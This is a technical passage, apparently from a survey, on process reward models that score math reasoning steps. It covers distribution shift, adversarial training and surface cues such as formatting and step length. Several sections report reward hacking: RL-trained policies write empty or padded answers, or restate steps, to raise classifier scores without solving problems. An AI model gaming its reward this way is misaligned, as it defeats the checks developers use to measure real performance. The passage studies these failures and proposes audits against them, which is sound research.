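The two training sets also differ in their problems, solutions and size, but Zhang and colleagues ran another experiment that changed only the labels. They trained two classifiers on the same 860,000 solutions. The one trained with Monte Carlo labels scored 74.0 on GSM8K, which has easy problems, and 19.8 on Omni-MATH, which has hard ones. The one trained with an LLM judge's labels scored 60.9 and 36.1. So the source of the labels can by itself reverse the classifiers' ranking between easy and hard problems.

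Monte Carlo labels don't always make a classifier too strict, though. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd was too lenient on Omni-MATH, where it passed nearly all sound solutions but missed nearly all errors. Its rollouts came from a different policy on different problems. A developer therefore can't predict from the labelling method whether a classifier will be too strict or too lenient, and needs some hard problems in the test set.

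### Another subject

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM, which had step labels only for MATH problems, on recent American school exams and mathematics competitions. Its overall lead of 9.1 points over the ORM varied by subject:

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
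| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |

The PRM answered about 27 more questions correctly than majority voting did, and about 17 of these were in the AMC, a mathematics competition. In the two new subjects, it gained about five questions in chemistry and two in physics. These gains are encouraging, but there were too few questions to measure transfer precisely. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, so its small overall lead came entirely from the AMC. The test used new problems, but the same policy wrote all the solutions, so it did not test either reward model on solutions from a different model.

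Chen and colleagues tested a larger change of subject, from mathematics to programming. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B into two classifiers, one trained on mathematics and one on code, and used each to choose among programs written by three policies. The table shows average accuracy over four programming benchmarks (HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench), calculated from the paper's individual results:

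| Policy | Majority voting | Mathematics classifier | Code classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics classifier did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, tied in two and did worse in two. Both losses were on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, where the code classifier led by 3.4 points with QwQ.

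These results show that a classifier trained on mathematics can help choose programs. They don't show that training on code has no benefit, because the mathematics data may have had better labels, which could have made up for the difference in subject. The mathematics data came from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, and Chen and colleagues kept only steps for which several language models agreed on where the error was. For the code data, language models both wrote the reasoning and labelled it.

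Chen and colleagues also investigated why the skill transfers. They compared responses by measuring how strongly each weight of a reference model reacted to them. Mathematics and code responses were more similar when the classifiers had selected them (30.95) than when they hadn't (26.75), so the classifiers seem to score the same kind of response highly in both subjects. In one example, a response that went back and reconsidered its reasoning got a higher score. The higher scores could reflect better reasoning or just a way of writing that often goes with it.

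The earlier study that trained its PRM on step labels from mathematics alone found mixed results on science and code, so a PRM may not work reliably on a subject it wasn't trained on.

### A stronger policy

Qwen's 7-billion-parameter classifier beat majority voting by 1.4 points in a best-of-8 test on solutions from a 7-billion-parameter policy. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the 72-billion-parameter version of that policy, the same classifier scored 69.9% and majority voting scored 70.2%. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter classifier still beat majority voting, but its lead shrank from 3.1 points to 0.5.

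One of the seven benchmarks causes the whole shortfall. On MMLU STEM, the science and technology questions, the small classifier scored 76.4% and voting 84.9%. On the other six, it beat voting by an average of 1.0 points, compared with 1.5 points for the weaker policy. The MMLU STEM results for three policies suggest what went wrong:

| Policy | Majority voting | Choices by Qwen's 7-billion-parameter classifier | At least one of eight solutions correct |
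|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.9% | 69.6% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 73.8% | 74.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 84.9% | 76.4% | 95.3% |

(For the first policy, the classifier chose among eight candidates for each next step instead of eight finished solutions.)

Voting improved by 23 points from the weakest policy to the strongest, while the classifier's choices improved by only 7. This is likely because the classifier's own knowledge of science limits it. Once the policy knows more than the classifier, the policy's most common answer is a better guide than the classifier's scores. All twelve reward models tested, including the two largest, did worse than voting on MMLU STEM with the 72-billion-parameter policy.

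A lack of training on the policy's solutions probably isn't the main cause. In their early experiments, Zhang and colleagues used training data that mixed solutions from 7- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models, and they probably trained the released classifier on a similar mix. A classifier can therefore be trained on a policy's solutions and still be unable to check them.

Chen and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their mathematics classifier beat voting by about 4.7 points with the 7-billion-parameter coding model, 2.4 with the 32-billion-parameter one and 1.1 with QwQ. The gains may have shrunk partly because there was less room for improvement, and QwQ also differs from the other two models in style.

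A classifier trained on a weaker policy's solutions can also help with a stronger policy. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) trained reward models on solutions from Mistral-MetaMath-7b and applied them to two stronger policies. The process reward models still helped, though less than with the original policy, while the ORM's performance dropped. For one of the stronger policies, OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, the paper measures the improvement against the 66.2% accuracy of a single solution, an easier baseline to beat than voting.

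### A different style of reasoning

Reasoning models often correct themselves as they write. In the running example, such a model might write "5x = 6x − 7", leave a blank line, and continue "Wait, 2 × 7 is 14, so 5x = 6x − 14." If a blank line ends a step, the first step is wrong but does no harm, because the next step corrects it. If a classifier was trained on conventional solutions, its training data contains few cases like this.

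Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested whether Qwen's 7-billion-parameter classifier can guide such models. At each step, the policy wrote five candidates, and the policy continued from the one with the highest score. The researchers used three reasoning models and four standard mathematics models. Each cell gives the accuracy of a single unguided attempt, followed by the accuracy with guidance:

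| Policy | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24% → 41.5% | 54% → 49.4% | 15% → 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% → 48.4% | 74% → 72.8% | 34% → 29.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% → 46.1% | 72% → 70.0% | 15% → 14.3% |
| **Standard models** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30% → 36.4% | 66% → 68.8% | 24% → 25.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 17% → 24.6% | 40% → 54.6% | 11% → 16.2% |
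| NuminaMath-7B | 19% → 21.6% | 43% → 52.2% | 10% → 14.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11% → 18.8% | 36% → 48.0% | 11% → 19.5% |

Guidance helped the standard models in all twelve comparisons and lowered the accuracy of the reasoning models in eight out of nine. In the ninth, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on OlympiadBench rose from 24% to 41.5%, which contradicts the paper's statement that guidance consistently fails to help reasoning models. The guided score is also higher than the 32% the model reached when a problem counted as solved if any of four unguided attempts was right. The increase from guidance could be an error in the table or a real effect that the paper doesn't explain.

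The other eight drops average about 2 points. On 500 problems, chance typically moves an accuracy of 70% by about 2 points, so several of these drops could be noise. The evidence for a lack of improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence for harm.

The test also lacks a control that picks one of the five candidates at random. Stopping a reasoning model at every blank line and restarting it might lower its accuracy whatever the classifier does. Random choice would measure that effect separately.

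### Does formatting explain the failure?

Dontsov and colleagues argue that the classifier scores reasoning models' solutions on their formatting instead of their mathematics, and they offer two kinds of evidence from the classifier's internals.

The researchers collected 12,000 steps from each policy and fitted a linear probe at every layer. A linear probe is a simple model that, here, predicts the classifier's final score from the hidden states at one layer. They measured each probe's quality by $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that it predicts. For standard models, $R^2$ was near zero in the early layers and rose in the second half of the network, while for reasoning models it was already above 0.6 at the second layer.

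Early layers mostly represent simple properties of the text, so this result suggests that simple properties correlate with the score. But the classifier may not use them to calculate it. For example, a reasoning model's text might alternate between remarks like "Let me check that again" and equations, and the classifier might score the remarks higher. A probe could then predict much of the score from the type of step, even if later layers compute whether the equations are correct. $R^2$ also depends on how much the scores vary. If nearly all steps from a standard model score close to 1, a probe on an early layer has little to predict except the rare errors, which are hard to recognise.

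For the other kind of evidence, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers can then look at the texts that activate a feature and guess what it represents. This autoencoder had 32,768 features per layer, of which about 60 were active at a time. At layer 15 of 28, Dontsov and colleagues gave each feature a preference score:

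$$\text{Score}_f = \frac{\bar a_f^{\text{reasoning}}}{\bar a_f^{\text{reasoning}} + \bar a_f^{\text{standard}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar a_f$ is the feature's average activation per token on each kind of text, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A score of 0.5 means the feature is equally active on both. They kept the 50 features that consistently scored above 0.7 across many pairs of policies and datasets. Ten of these responded to mathematical content or the structure of mathematical writing. The other 40, or 80%, responded to formatting, such as blank space, punctuation and special characters.

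The 80% figure describes only 50 of the 32,768 features. The researchers selected those 50 because they were more active on text from reasoning models. Reasoning models differ from standard ones more obviously in formatting than in mathematics, so this selection method would tend to find formatting features in almost any language model. The result doesn't mean that 80% of the classifier's features, or of its score, depend on formatting.

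More importantly, the researchers didn't switch off any of these features to see whether the score changed. The classifier could represent blank lines but ignore them when it judges a step. The backbone may well have contained the same features before it was trained on step labels. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) also trains a sparse autoencoder on a PRM's hidden states and looks for features linked to wrongly high scores, but it then adjusts the reward to remove their influence. Doing the same with the 40 formatting features would test Dontsov and colleagues' explanation. If formatting caused the failure, removing the features' influence should make guidance useful again.

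Other explanations fit the accuracy results equally well. A reasoning model can often repair a bad step later, so choosing the best next step may matter less. Its solutions also contain many more steps, so the classifier has more chances to choose badly. The classifier may also penalise useful corrections, because its developers probably cut off the training solutions after the first error.

DeepSeekMath-7B was trained with reinforcement learning but did not learn to write long deliberations, and guidance still helped it. Dontsov and colleagues conclude from this that the deliberation, not reinforcement learning itself, causes the problem. This is plausible but depends on a single model. They also acknowledge that they tested only one PRM and had no access to its training data.

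### Mixing policies and relabelling

An obvious remedy is to train on solutions from several policies. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen models but didn't compare it with training on solutions from one policy. Ding and colleagues' classifier gained 2.3 points on ProcessBench when they added solutions from two other models, but the added solutions also nearly doubled the size of the training set.

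When Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on 400,000 examples from each source, the one trained on a filtered combination of PRM800K and Math-Shepherd did better than those trained on either dataset alone. They attribute this partly to diversity, but the filtering could also explain it because it removed or corrected labels.

PRM800K is evidence that training solutions don't have to come from several policies. Its solutions all came from a single GPT-4-based policy, yet the classifier trained on it scored far higher on the three harder subsets of ProcessBench than the one trained on Monte Carlo labels for solutions from several Qwen models. Mixing policies is still sensible when it takes little extra work, especially if it adds a new style of writing.

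Developers can also label solutions from each new policy and retrain the classifier. If the labels mark correctness, the old ones remain valid, and developers only have to label the new solutions. If they are Monte Carlo labels, the old ones estimate the old policy's chance of success, so a classifier meant to predict the new policy's success also needs new rollouts from the old steps.

There is little evidence that regular retraining helps, and Lightman and colleagues saw no improvement when they tried it during data collection. Retraining also can't supply knowledge that the backbone lacks, so it may not fix a failure like the one on MMLU STEM.

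### Adversarial training

Instead of waiting for a new policy to make new mistakes, developers can train a model to invent them. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator and a classifier against each other. Both start from Llama-3.1-8B. The generator takes a correct step from a reference solution to a MATH problem and rewrites it, and the classifier judges the result:

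| Rewritten step | Classifier's verdict | Generator's reward | Classifier's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | correct | +1 | −1 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | +1 |
| still correct | correct | −1 | +1 |
| still correct | wrong | −1 | −1 |

For example, the generator might change "5x = 6x − 14" to "5x = 6x − 7". It earns a point only if the classifier labels the wrong step correct. As the classifier improves, the generator has to make subtler mistakes. On one dice problem, it first miscounted the odd faces and later took a plain average instead of a weighted one.

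The two models take turns, with five updates each. Half of the classifier's training steps are correct ones from the reference solutions, and half are errors from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that it doesn't forget old mistakes. Because such contests can go round in circles, the researchers use an update that takes the previous gradient into account:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\big(2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\big)$$

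Here $z$ holds the weights of both models, $F$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate. They also reward varied outputs and penalise large departures from the starting models.

The researchers used the classifier to guide four policies that had no part in its training. This table shows its lead in percentage points over ReST-MCTS, a method that trains a PRM on labels from tree search:

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-3-27B | Gemma-3-12B |
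|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| JEEBench | +1.2 | +4.7 | +4.1 | +2.4 |
| OlympiadBench | +5.1 | +5.7 | +6.4 | +3.7 |
| AIME25 | +3.5 | +2.3 | +1.3 | +3.1 |
| AMC | +3.3 | +2.0 | −0.4 | +1.4 |

Adversarial training didn't help on MATH, the dataset used for that training, but it helped in nearly every test on other problems. This is the pattern one would want from a remedy for distribution shift. The paper reports an average lead of 3.4 points, but the leads in the table average 2.3. On JEEBench, which draws on Indian engineering entrance exams, it reports 5.3 points, but the leads average 3.1. At least one of the paper's averages doesn't match its own results. It gives 72.6% for ReST-MCTS with Gemma-3-27B, but the five scores average 79.9%.

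The results on SciBench, a set of university science problems, require even more caution. The adversarial classifier led ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points overall. With Gemma-3-12B as the policy, it scored between 3% and 4% higher than ReST-MCTS, in relative terms, in all ten fields. Gains measured separately on small sets of questions would normally vary much more. With the same policy, a prompting method that used no trained PRM scored 47.6%, higher than both the adversarial classifier (43.2%) and ReST-MCTS.

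The experiment also weakens the claim that PRMs can't help reasoning models. Both papers report results for GPT-OSS-20B. On MATH-500, Juneja and colleagues report 91.0% with either classifier and 78.0% for voting over five solutions, whereas Qwen's classifier gave no improvement in Dontsov and colleagues' test. The two set-ups differ in more than the classifier, so we can't tell which difference explains the results.

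Adversarial training is worthwhile only if it is stable. With GPT-OSS-20B, removing the term that rewards varied outputs lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 85.2% to 80.9%, and replacing the special update lowered it to 79.2%. Both altered versions did worse on average than ReST-MCTS. Adversarial training also takes more compute than training on a fixed dataset.

The labels can also be wrong, because an automatic check assigns them by comparing each rewritten step's words, numbers and order of operations with the reference. The check might mark a valid rewrite such as "x = 14" as wrong because it skips a step. The generator would then gain a point, and the classifier would lose one, whenever the classifier correctly accepted the rewrite. A generator trained to find the classifier's mistakes can therefore also learn to produce valid steps that the check mislabels.

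The classifier learns only about errors the generator can produce. Juneja and colleagues found that it often failed to flag steps that apply a theorem without checking its conditions, such as using a test for alternating series on a series whose terms don't alternate. They suspect the generator rarely makes such errors.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses a simpler procedure for models that score whole responses by human preference. It adds about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the training data, retrains the model from scratch and attacks it again. Training stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked. This gives developers a clear stopping point, although a different attack might still succeed.

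### Deciding when to retrain

A new policy isn't by itself a reason to retrain. Developers can find out whether they need to with a few hundred labelled solutions:

1. **Collect solutions from the new policy.** Use problems like those the classifier will face, and have people mark the first error in about 100 flawed and 100 sound solutions. With 100 solutions, an accuracy near 60% is uncertain by about 5 points, so treat only drops of 10 points or more as clear.
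2. **Find out which shift causes the drop.** Test the new policy on the old problems and the old policy on the new problems. Report each subject separately, because one benchmark can account for the whole loss, as MMLU STEM did.
3. **Adjust the cut-off.** Choose a new one on half of the labelled solutions and test it on the other half. If this restores the accuracy, the classifier still ranks steps well and doesn't need retraining.
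4. **Compare the classifier with majority voting.** Use the same solutions for both. If voting wins in one subject, use voting there while looking for the cause.
5. **Try a small amount of new training data.** Label a few thousand steps from the new policy, add them to the old data and retrain. Test the result on both old and new solutions that were not used in training.
6. **Retrain fully only if the small trial helps.** If it doesn't, the backbone may lack the necessary knowledge, and a larger backbone or a critic model is a better next step.

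Suppose a classifier used to find 63% of first errors and pass 89% of sound solutions, for an F1 of 73.8. On the new policy's solutions, it finds 45% and passes 70%, for an F1 of 54.8. A new cut-off changes these figures to 52% and 66% and raises F1 only to 58.2. The classifier is worse at separating correct steps from wrong ones in the new solutions, so the small training trial is worth running. If the new cut-off had brought F1 back to 72, the developer could have kept the old weights.

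## Surface cues that classifiers learn instead of correctness

A classifier that does well on familiar solutions but badly on solutions from a new policy may have learned a surface cue, a feature of the text that correlates with correctness in the training data but doesn't make a step correct. Step length, a confident tone, a plausible final answer and formatting could all be such cues. Dontsov and colleagues suspected formatting but never varied it on its own.

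Training with cross-entropy rewards a classifier for using such cues. Suppose half of the training steps include a check of the result, and 95% of these are correct, compared with 85% of the others. A classifier that can't detect errors in the algebra has an average loss of 0.325 if it scores every step 0.90. Its loss falls to 0.311 if it scores steps with a check 0.95 and the rest 0.85. These scores are well calibrated on solutions like the training data, but they become misleading when a new policy adds a check to every step, right or wrong.

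### Controlled edits

Accuracy on held-out solutions can't expose a cue that predicts the held-out labels as well. A controlled edit can, because it changes either the cue or the correctness of a step and leaves the other alone. Here are four versions of step 4 of the running example, with invented scores:

| | Plain | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "So 5x = 6x − 7." 0.30 | "Clearly, 5x = 6x − 7." 0.54 |
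| Correct | "So 5x = 6x − 14." 0.90 | "Clearly, 5x = 6x − 14." 0.96 |

The scores should differ between the rows but not between the columns. Here, "clearly" adds 1 to the logit of both steps. That raises the wrong step's score above a cut-off of 0.5 but barely changes the correct step's score, which was already close to 1. This cue would look harmless in a test that used only correct solutions, so testers should include flawed solutions and compare logits as well as scores.

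### Ignoring the problem

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question from the input and found that reward models still picked good solutions. They tested three PRMs and one ORM. They used only the last-step score from each PRM, so the results provide little evidence about scores in the middle of a solution.

The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, recalculated from the paper's individual results. The Skywork models selected from 16 solutions generated by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, and the Llama models selected from eight generated by a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy.

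| Reward model | One solution, no selection | Right question | No question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork PRM, 7 billion | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.5% |
| Llama PRM, 8 billion | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| Llama ORM, 8 billion | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

The losses from removing the question look small for the Skywork models, but selection with those models gained only two or three points even with the question included. The Llama PRM produced a larger gain, and removing the question cut it by about a quarter.

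An unrelated question did more harm than a missing one, wiping out the whole gain for three of the four models, so these results don't show that the models ignore the question. Xu and colleagues found that removing the question shifted the smaller Skywork model's scores the least, and that changing the question's numbers shifted them the most on GSM8K.

Much of a solution can also be checked without the question. A reader who hasn't seen the problem can still tell that step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, but not whether "the denominator is 3x − 7" matches the problem. A classifier that works without the question may therefore be checking the algebra, which is part of its job, but it can't catch a misreading of the problem without seeing the question.

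### Fluent but wrong reasoning

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, made eight kinds of edit to ProcessBench solutions or their questions and measured the average change in the overall score. As the overall score, they used the lowest step score for Qwen's 7-billion-parameter classifier and the last step score for Skywork's.

| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen | Skywork |
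|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | no | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | no | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the wording shorter | no | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | no | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | debatable | −0.07 | −0.20 |

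Both classifiers barely reacted to rewording, but they missed different kinds of corrupted logic. Qwen's classifier reacted strongly to changed numbers and false assumptions but much less to an unrelated question. Skywork's hardly reacted to added assumptions.

The paper gives conflicting results on which classifier handles unrelated questions better. Its text describes a typical drop of about 0.8 for Skywork and almost none for Qwen, but its table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen. A drop of 0.8 can't be typical for Skywork if its average is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so either the text or the table must be wrong.

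*Reward Under Attack* concludes that current PRMs are closer to fluency detectors than to reasoning checkers. That is too strong for Qwen's classifier, whose score fell by about 0.8 on two of the corruptions. It may also be an unfair description of Skywork's, which estimates the chance of success. In the paper's example, the edit inserts the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20. A solution can include that assumption without using it and still reach the right answer, so the edit should lower a score for step correctness but need not lower an estimated chance of success as much.

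Even though the average score from Qwen's classifier fell sharply, many solutions with an added assumption kept a high score. The average hides these cases, which matter most. Tiwari and colleagues found that policies trained to maximise scores like these can earn near-perfect scores while solving few problems.

### Length, order and number of steps

The evidence conflicts on whether length affects PRM scores. *CoLD* (2025) reports that PRMs give longer steps higher scores even when the meaning and correctness stay the same. The 2025 version of *Reward Under Attack*, which introduced a benchmark of edited solutions called PRM-BiasBench, found PRMs generally robust to changes in wording and length.

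Tiwari and colleagues could have missed a length effect because of how they measured the change. Changing the numbers in the question lowered Qwen's average score by 0.85, so those solutions must have averaged at least 0.85 before the change, which left little room to rise. The lowest step score also stays the same if the edit raises only the other steps' scores. A fairer test would lengthen wrong steps and compare each step's score before and after.

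In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of solution structure by adding steps that restate earlier ones, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and adding confidence words. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the 4,687 solutions and put an error into about half of them. The table shows the correlation between a solution's average step score and whether its final answer was right, and how that correlation changed after each edit. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

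| Model | Before editing | Restating steps | New order | Confidence words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | −0.128 | −0.152 | −0.011 |
| Qwen | 0.434 | −0.089 | −0.035 | −0.015 |
| Skywork | 0.412 | −0.048 | −0.115 | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | −0.093 | −0.049 | −0.010 |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | +0.059 | +0.014 | −0.002 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted critic | 0.340 | −0.010 | −0.014 | −0.006 |

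Edits to confidence words had little effect on the classifiers. Changes to the number and order of steps mattered more, and different classifiers were vulnerable to different edits. RLHFlow's classifier looks robust only because its scores had little relation to correctness even before the edits.

Part of the effect of extra steps comes from averaging, not from the classifier. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and an edit adds $m$ steps with an average of $\bar r_{new}$, the overall average changes by

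$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{new} - \bar r)$$

The flawed solution in the running example has an average step score of 0.696. Adding two restating steps that each score 0.95 raises the average to 0.769, an increase of 10.4%. Both added steps are correct, so their high scores are justified. The minimum stays at 0.30, and the product falls from 0.10 to 0.09.

Shihab and colleagues count a solution as inflated when its score rises by more than 10%. Restating steps inflated 47.6% of solutions for Qwen's classifier, close to the share of solutions that contained a deliberate error. Averaging the step scores would produce roughly this result if the scores of most flawed solutions rose that much and those of most correct solutions, already near 1, could not. The same inflation is unlikely when a developer uses the minimum or the product instead.

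Averaging explains less for Math-Shepherd. Restating steps slightly lowered its average score, by 0.027, and adding random neutral filler reduced the correlation by only 0.012. The content of the added steps therefore seems to matter.

Averaging also cannot explain the effect of reordering steps, because the number of steps stays the same. Reordering inflated the scores of 32.8% of solutions for Math-Shepherd and 30.2% for Skywork. Annotators rejected 11.3% of the reordered solutions they checked as faulty. They checked only a sample of 500 edited solutions across all three edits, so other faulty ones probably stayed in the data. Faulty reasoning could explain some of the lower scores, but not so many higher ones.

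### The final answer

A classifier could also get good results by checking whether the final answer looks right. Zhang and colleagues looked for this by counting how often the lowest step score in a solution fell on the last step. The share was above 40% for four of the eleven PRMs: EurusPRM-Stage1 (54.6%), EurusPRM-Stage2 (52.9%), Math-Shepherd's original classifier (44.5%) and Skywork-PRM-7B (42.2%). The lowest share was 9.1%. They conclude that some PRMs have shifted from judging the process towards judging the outcome.

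If the lowest score fell on a step at random, the last step would have it in 20% of five-step solutions and 11% of nine-step ones. Qwen's two released classifiers are within that range, at 17.5% and 18.0%, and the four classifiers with the highest rates are well above it.

A classifier could have a legitimate reason to give its lowest score at the end of a flawed solution. An early mistake often becomes obvious only when the final answer makes no sense, and by then the classifier can't lower its earlier scores. A score that estimates the chance of success should also tend to be lowest at the end. This fits the four high scorers, because the two EurusPRM models derive their step scores from outcome labels, Math-Shepherd's labels come from rollouts, and Skywork's score estimates success.

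But the type of label isn't the whole explanation. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen backbone on Math-Shepherd's data, the share was 9.8%, less than a quarter of the original classifier's share.

The count also mixes correct and incorrect solutions. In a correct solution, the scores might be 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996, and it hardly matters which is lowest. A more informative test would take solutions with a known first error and edit the ending. If step 4 of the running example stays wrong but step 5 is changed to the correct answer, "So x = 14", the score of step 4 can't change, and the overall score should stay low too. If the correct answer raises the overall score, the selection depends on the answer.

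### Summing step rewards

When a policy learns to exploit step scores, the classifier may not be the only cause. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) attributes the problem mainly to how reinforcement learning combines the scores. The usual method credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. In the running example, the total from step 1 is 3.48. Adding a harmless step with a score of 0.95 would raise it to 4.43 without bringing the solution any closer to 14.

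The paper shows this with a real training example in which the wrong steps had negative rewards. Summing the rewards made the introductory steps more likely and the faulty calculation less likely. Repeated updates like this taught the policy to plan at length and never solve the problem.

Their method, PURE, uses the lowest reward instead of the sum. Every step up to the worst one gets credit equal to the worst reward, and later steps get none. In practice, PURE gives each reward $r_i$ a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

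$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

A small $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest reward. With the paper's $T = 0.1$, the five scores in the running example give a total of 0.33, close to the minimum of 0.30. Adding a harmless step hardly changes the total.

Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on PRM800K and used it to reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With summing, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the policy's average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% to about 30%. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The best saved policy averaged 48.3%, the same as one trained only on checked final answers. (The paper prints 49.3% for the classifier's policy, but its five results average 48.3%.)

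This supports Cheng and colleagues' diagnosis of the early collapse, since the classifier was the same in both runs. But with PURE, the policy still began to exploit the classifier's scores at update 270, and this eventually happened in every run that used the classifier alone. The policy wrote irrelevant or even empty answers, which contain no mistake for a step classifier to find. They regard this as a limit of models that read from left to right, because the score for a step can't take into account that nothing follows it.

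Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. Combining these checks with the classifier also beat the classifier alone by 2.0 and 3.0 points with two other starting models.

### Remedies and their costs

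Training on edited pairs attacks a cue directly, but only if the pairs have the right design. Suppose a step's logit is $z = aq + bu$, where $q$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and $u$ is 1 if the cue is present. The pairwise loss depends on the difference between the two logits. If both steps have the cue, or neither does, $b$ cancels out:

$$z^+ - z^- = a$$

Such pairs teach the classifier about correctness, but they leave the weight on the cue unchanged. To remove that weight, the training data needs pairs in which only one step has the cue. When the wrong step has the cue and the correct one doesn't, the difference is $a - b$, and training lowers $b$. Training only on these pairs would eventually teach the classifier that the cue signals an error. With equal numbers of $a - b$ and $a + b$ pairs, the loss is lowest at $b = 0$, so all four cells of the table on confident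 wording belong in the training data.

The closest measured results come from Agrawal and colleagues. Training on pairs made Qwen's classifier accept fewer wrong steps but reject more correct ones. They also report accuracy gains of up to 33% in Best-of-N and up to 22% when the scores guide a search. Their pairs didn't hold style fixed, so the results don't show how much the classifier's use of surface cues changed.

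Another option is to penalise score changes under paraphrase. The developer adds a term such as $\lambda (z_t - z'_t)^2$ to the loss, where $z_t$ and $z'_t$ are the logits of a step and its paraphrase. This roughly doubles the training compute, and someone has to check that the paraphrases preserve the mathematics. If $\lambda$ is too large, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to give every step the same score.

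No one seems to have published a measurement of this penalty on a step classifier. For ordinary solutions, it could correct little in the two classifiers that Tiwari and colleagues tested, because rewording moved their scores by only 0.01 or 0.02 on average. It could matter more once a policy has trained on the scores. With the smallest Skywork classifier as the reward, the policy's average score on new problems rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after, and rewording its solutions lowered the score to 0.472. The paper attributes this drop, which is 43% of the gain, to style. The remaining 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better mathematics, since the policy still solved almost none of its training problems.

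Detecting manipulated solutions has worked less well. Shihab and colleagues tried three methods on Math-Shepherd's classifier:

| Method | Added steps detected | New order detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lower of the classifier's and a critic's scores | 19% | 34% | 5–6% |
| Subtract a penalty for each step | 13% | 22% | 4–5% |
| Flag scores outside the normal range | 0% | 0% | 1% |

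If one solution in ten had added steps, only 30% of the solutions the first method flagged would actually have them. The first two methods also compare the edited solution's score with the original's, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The last method fails because the edited solutions' scores stay within the usual range.

### A short audit

A builder can test for the main cues with about 100 sound and 100 flawed solutions to problems outside the training set. These edits use the correct solution to the fraction problem, except for the last, which starts from the flawed one:

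| Edit | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a step | "Let x be the numerator." | verdicts stay the same |
| Change the question | "7 less" becomes "9 less" | step 2 fails |
| Change one step | 6x − 14 becomes 6x − 7 | step 4 fails |
| Add a restating step | "So far, the fraction is x/(3x − 7)." | the original steps keep their verdicts |
| Spoil the answer | "So x = 15." | only step 5 fails |
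| Repair only the answer | step 4 stays wrong, step 5 gives 14 | the overall score stays low |

A second person should check each edit, since a careless paraphrase can introduce a mistake or fix one. The builder should also apply the rewording and restating edits to flawed solutions, and record the change in logits and the share of verdicts that flip. If 10 of 200 solutions flip, the rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The builder should combine step scores into an overall score using the same rule as the finished system, such as the product or the minimum.

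If the builder will use the scores to train a policy, the audit has to continue during training. The builder can hold out some problems with known answers, test the policy on them at every checkpoint, and stop training when the average step score keeps rising but accuracy doesn't. Rewording a sample of the policy's solutions at each checkpoint and scoring them again shows whether the policy has started raising its scores through style.
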